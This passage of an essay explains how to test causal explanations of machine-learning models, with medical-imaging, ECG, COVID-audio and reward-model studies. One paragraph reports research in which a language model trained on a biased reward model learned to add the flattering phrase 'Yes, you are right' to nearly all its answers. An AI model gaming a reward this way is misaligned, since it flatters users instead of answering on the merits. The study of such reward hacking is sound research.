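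No developer could write a causal justification for these patterns, so a strict reviewer would reject them all, and the model would lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. But anyone who can alter an image slightly can use the same patterns to make a model give the wrong answer. A company that checks images uploaded by strangers therefore has a good reason to accept the loss. A hospital that analyses slides from its own laboratory has less reason to, as long as it keeps the same equipment.

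## Turning a causal story into a test it can fail

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical signals, but researchers have trained models to detect cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, from ECGs alone. *Non-Causal Inference*, an essay by a member of a medical AI research group, describes how the group looked for an explanation. Advanced cirrhosis can fill the abdomen with fluid (ascites), which dampens the heart's signals. If the group's cirrhosis model was detecting ascites, it should do worse on patients who had cirrhosis without ascites, and a model trained to detect ascites should be good at finding cirrhosis. Both predictions were right, although the essay gives no figures.

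Ascites is a real effect of cirrhosis, so a reviewer might well have approved it as a feature. But doctors can often see ascites at a glance. A model that relies on it gives the least help to patients whose disease is not yet obvious, who have the most to gain from screening.

The strong version of the proposed requirement accepts a causal account only if it has survived tests it could have failed. Suppose a developer says that a chest X-ray model detects pneumonia from lung opacity and ignores the hospital's marker. Adding opacity to an image of a clear lung should then raise the predicted risk, and adding a marker should not. Covering the markers should leave accuracy about the same. At a hospital where many patients have cloudy lungs because of heart failure, the model should give more false alarms. If it doesn't, it is probably using something other than opacity. Hill valued this kind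 of experiment most, and a developer can run most of these tests on a computer.

### Changing one thing at a time

A stress test changes part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change a model's estimate of how much a reviewer liked a restaurant. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, gave this idea a formal definition. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text that the reviewer would have written if Z had been z. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

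f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

Nobody can observe what a critic would have written about the same film in another genre, and swapping one actor's name for another is a crude substitute. Veitch and colleagues therefore worked out what pattern an invariant model must show in ordinary data, and found that it depends on the causal direction.

A critic writes a review to explain a star rating, so predicting the rating from the text is anti-causal. Suppose 80% of the comedies in a collection have good ratings, but only 40% of the horror films do. An invariant model should still predict more good ratings for comedies. But among films with the same rating, its predictions should have the same distribution for both genres.

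Predicting how many people will find a product review helpful means predicting an effect from its cause, because readers vote after reading the text. Suppose positive reviews get more votes only because book reviews tend to be positive and book buyers vote generously. An invariant model's predictions should then have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews, without first grouping the reviews by votes.

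Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon clothing reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an irrelevant signal that was correlated with the review's score, then trained models with a penalty for departing from one of the two patterns. Reversing the signal changed 1.4% of predictions with the penalty that matched the causal direction, and at best 2.8% with the other. Models that passed this stress test with the other penalty also lost a lot of accuracy. In a test on real reviews, the wrong penalty made an anti-causal model more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

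A developer who gets the causal direction wrong may run the wrong check. Even the right check can't prove invariance, because it compares groups of predictions, and changes in individual predictions can cancel out.

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to reward models. They added "Yes, you are right" to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. For 92.67% of test prompts, a language model trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers. A penalty applied across all answers reduced this share to 62.64%, and one applied separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 19.78%. The user's suggestion in these prompts was always correct, so the experiment measured reliance on a stock phrase rather than willingness to endorse mistakes.

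The penalty that worked best there did badly on film reviews. Wang and colleagues arranged the training data so that all the positive reviews mentioned a particular subject, such as music. On reviews that mentioned music, the separate penalty reduced the bias most but lowered accuracy from 74% to 56%, while the overall penalty raised accuracy to 88%. Removing a dependence can remove information the model needs, so a developer has to measure both bias and accuracy.

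It is difficult to change one quality of an answer without changing others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes pairs of answers edited to differ mainly in one quality that ought to matter, but warns that the edit may also alter irrelevant qualities. To counter this, it takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question, and labels them a tie. Since neither answer is relevant to the new question, the reward model learns not to favour an answer merely for irrelevant qualities such as bullet points.

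*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a reward model whose average score for mathematical answers hardly varied with their length (standard deviation 0.03). This is an improvement only if length should not matter for those answers. People prefer longer answers to some prompts, so the developer has to state how the score should respond to a change in length before running the test.

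### Realistic changes to medical images

Stress tests for medical images usually change something simple, such as brightness. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generative model to show what a patient's X-ray might have looked like on another manufacturer's scanner. The model changed the scanner's effect on the image while largely preserving the patient's anatomy.

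Researchers trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on X-rays from one of two manufacturers, and compared the change in performance on generated images with the change on real images from the other manufacturer. The correlation between the two changes was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple tests, sharpening the images. Tests on the generated images also correctly predicted that performance would improve when classifiers moved from one manufacturer's scanners to the other's, and worsen in the reverse direction. They were less accurate for mammograms, where the correlation was 0.69 and they underestimated how much performance would fall.

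The generative model was trained on images from both manufacturers' scanners. Those images didn't need diagnoses, so the method is useful when a hospital has many scans but few confirmed cases. But the model couldn't have imitated a scanner that was missing from its training images. Stammel and colleagues also had to assume a causal diagram in which scanner and sex each affect the image and neither affects the other.

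A generator can also change things that don't affect the classifier's output, as happened in DeGrave's skin-cancer audit. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) proposes building the altered image without a generator, from the parts that affect the classifier's output.

### Removing or weakening a feature

Removing part of an image can test a claim about where a model finds its information. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* studied networks that could predict a patient's race from heart scans. If the networks were detecting differences between hearts, erasing the heart should have made their predictions much worse. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers erased the heart, but was lower when they cropped the scans tightly around it. This suggests that most of the information came from elsewhere, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts.

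Age is harder to remove, because its effects are spread across a whole chest X-ray. Age also raises the risk of many diseases, so using it may be justified. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) developed a method for such cases in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. They called the use of age a shortcut if it made a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. This differs from the conserved-path definition, because a feature that makes a model less fair may still work the same way everywhere.

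Shortcut testing varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute. Brown and colleagues trained 125 versions of a model that detects fluid around the lungs. Each version had a second output that predicted age, and the researchers adjusted training to push the model to store more or less information about age. They measured how accurately a simple predictor could work out a patient's age from each version's internal activity, and how much the version's error rates varied with age. If the model was using age as a shortcut, versions that stored less information about it should be fairer.

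The table shows the correlation between unfairness and the error in predicting age. A negative correlation means that versions with less information about age tended to be fairer.

| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| X-rays selected to increase the age difference | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
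| X-rays selected to balance age | Close to zero | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Skin images, for acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The acne model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients. The test did not confirm the natural explanation, that the model had learned to associate acne with youth. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different in older people. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, though, because the acne model's result of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-rays.

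The amount of information a model encoded about age was not enough to predict its fairness. Brown and colleagues compared versions of a model that encoded age about equally well. Performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in versions trained on balanced data, and by 47% in versions trained on biased data.

The method requires records of the attribute, as well as enough resources to train a model many times. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes a test that works on a model that has already been trained, but the test gives only correlational evidence of what the model relies on. SHIFT, which switches off features inside a network, is a more direct test when someone can identify the features.

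### Matched controls

A researcher can also change who is in the test without changing the model. Matching means choosing people with and without a disease who are alike in other characteristics, so that a model can't use them to tell the two groups apart.

By July 2022, 93 published papers had reported evidence that AI could detect COVID-19 from sounds such as coughing, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) collected recordings from 67,842 people in the UK, of whom 23,514 had tested positive. Their best model had an AUC of 0.846 on a random test set. When they matched people by age, gender and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.619.

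They chose what to match by drawing a causal diagram of how people had joined the study:

```
COVID-19  -->  symptoms  -->  enrolment  <--  COVID-19
```

Most people in one of the main recruitment groups had taken a test because they had symptoms, and infection also affected who enrolled. This selection strengthened the association between COVID-19 and symptoms among participants. The correlation was 0.66 under this kind of recruitment, compared with 0.15 in a simulated random sample of the population.

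Coughing is a real effect of COVID-19, and matching by symptoms removed its contribution by design, much as the hip-fracture study removed what doctors already knew. The lower score after matching therefore doesn't mean that the model had relied on something unrelated to the disease. The result shows that the recordings added little to what people could report themselves. In a test group designed to resemble the general population, the audio model scored 0.733, a questionnaire about symptoms and personal details scored 0.757, and the two together scored 0.787. Some of the 0.619 that remained after matching may have come from differences nobody recorded, such as background noise.

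Researchers can do the opposite of matching and strengthen a suspected confounder. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict race from heart ultrasound videos, varying how closely race was associated with age or sex in the training data. The AUC for predicting race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. When they instead varied the racial mix while predicting age or sex, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84.

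This shows that a model can predict race through age or sex, but not how much an ordinary model does so. In the hospital's own data, matching patients by sex lowered the AUC for identifying White patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

### Testing where the path is broken

External validation can test a causal account if the developer chooses a site where a particular path is broken. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) did something close to this in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, using the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour slides from many hospitals. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, and a network could identify which hospital a slide came from with an average AUC of at least 0.964 for each of six cancers. Patients also differed between hospitals, so a model could use the staining to predict a patient's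 tumour type or survival.

The usual random test puts slides from the same hospital in both the training and test data. Howard and colleagues instead kept all of a hospital's slides together, so no model was tested on a hospital it had trained on. They tried to predict 58 characteristics of patients and tumours, and 56 were predictable under the usual test. When the hospitals were kept apart, the AUC fell for 51 of those 56, and 20 were no longer detectable. The average fall across all 58 was 0.069, and the largest was 0.291.

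This is good evidence that the usual test was too easy, but it doesn't show that staining caused every fall, since a new hospital also has different patients. A developer who suspects the staining could look for a hospital that stains its slides differently but treats similar patients. Better still, a second laboratory could stain more tissue from the same tumours. If the model still works on the new slides but fails at other hospitals, the staining is probably not the main problem.

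### An example with 100 features

The benefit of adding a test to a review of causal stories depends on how many features the developer has found. As an invented example, suppose a model uses 100 features, 20 of them shortcuts. Reviewers read a causal story for each feature and reject half of the shortcuts and a quarter of the sound features. A later test eliminates 80% of the remaining shortcuts and 10% of the remaining sound features.

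The table also covers the case where nobody has recovered 8 of the 20 shortcuts. The model still uses those 8, but nobody can ask for an account of them or test them individually. The fractions in the table are averages.

| | Shortcuts left, all recovered | Share | Shortcuts left, 8 unrecovered | Share | Sound features left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| After review | 10 | 14% | 14 | 19% | 60 |
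| After review and test | 2 | 3.6% | 9.2 | 15% | 54 |
| After test without review | 4 | 5.3% | 10.4 | 13% | 72 |

If the developer has recovered every feature, the review alone achieves little, but following it with the test reduces the share of shortcuts to 3.6%. If 8 shortcuts are unrecovered, the share falls only to 15%. Even a perfect reviewer and a perfect test would leave those 8, so unrecovered features limit what any process that checks features one at a time can achieve. Testing the whole model at a new hospital might reveal the harm they do, but not which features cause it.

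The calculation assumes that the review and the test make independent mistakes, so the test catches 80% of shortcuts even among those with convincing stories. This may be too optimistic. If a developer uses the same mistaken causal diagram to write the story and design the test, a shortcut that passes the review will often pass the test too. If the test caught only 40% of the shortcuts that passed review, 6 would remain when all had been recovered, making up 10% of the accepted features.

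The last row of the table shows a drawback of using stories to reject features. Adding the review to the test removes at most two more shortcuts, but it also removes 18 more sound features. With so many sound features gone, when 8 shortcuts are unrecovered, shortcuts make up a larger share of the remaining features with the review than without it.

### What the story adds to a test

A causal story is more useful for choosing tests than for deciding which features to reject. No one can run every possible test. Matching people on 20 yes-or-no characteristics would create 1,048,576 groups, more than 15 times the number of people in the COVID-19 audio study. Coppock and colleagues could choose a few characteristics to match on because they had an account of how people came to enrol.

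The story can also show where people should not use the model. If an audio model detects COVID-19 mainly through symptoms, a health service should not rely on it to find infected people without symptoms. A developer could state this limit before collecting any recordings from such people, then check it when the recordings become available.

To make a causal account testable, developers would need to specify what the model detects. "Cirrhosis changes the ECG" is true whether the model detects ascites or an early effect on the heart, so it doesn't help anyone choose a test. "The model detects changes that appear before ascites" could be disproved by testing the model on patients without ascites.

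### The case for testing without a story

Some philosophers think that a good enough record of accuracy makes a causal story unnecessary. Vandenburgh, who disagrees, calls this position computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing a model's output if the model is usually right in the setting where they use it. A strange feature matters only if it makes the model less accurate there. A high score on a curated test set isn't enough for reliabilists, who may also want a history of successful use.

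Research on ECGs and liver disease gives this view some support. American College of Gastroenterology (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 98 primary care teams at 45 practices to receive alerts from an ECG model or to provide usual care. Such a trial can show whether the alerts help patients without showing what the model detects. ICT&Health's *AI-ECG enables earlier detection of advanced liver disease* (2025) reports that a Mayo Clinic model helped clinicians find twice as many patients with serious liver disease before symptoms appeared. Someone who assumed that such models only detect ascites might have rejected a useful one.

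Testing at many hospitals can also expose a shortcut that nobody has identified, which feature-by-feature review cannot do. But the evidence covers only the kinds of hospital in the sample. A model that works at 20 randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at 14% of all hospitals, because a sample of that size would miss all the failing ones about 5% of the time. And if hospitals later buy new scanners or treat different patients, even a much larger sample from the past may not represent them.

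Broad testing is also expensive. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a paper from a US policy think tank, notes that an independent tester would need images from many kinds of patients and machines, and experts to label them. The results would describe the device only as it was when tested. Current testing is much less thorough. The paper cites a study of 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, which found that only about half had reported clinical performance studies at the time of approval.

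Paragon Health Institute proposes software that compares each patient's image with the device's training and test data and warns the doctor if the image is unusual. This needs no causal story and could detect an unfamiliar scanner, but it would miss a change that leaves the data looking familiar. For example, if a hospital stopped sending asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, their records on arrival would look the same as before, but their risk of dying would rise.

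Someone who knew why those patients had been surviving could predict the problem before any of them died. The prediction would depend on that explanation being right, but the hospital would at least know which policy change should prompt it to stop using the model and retest it.
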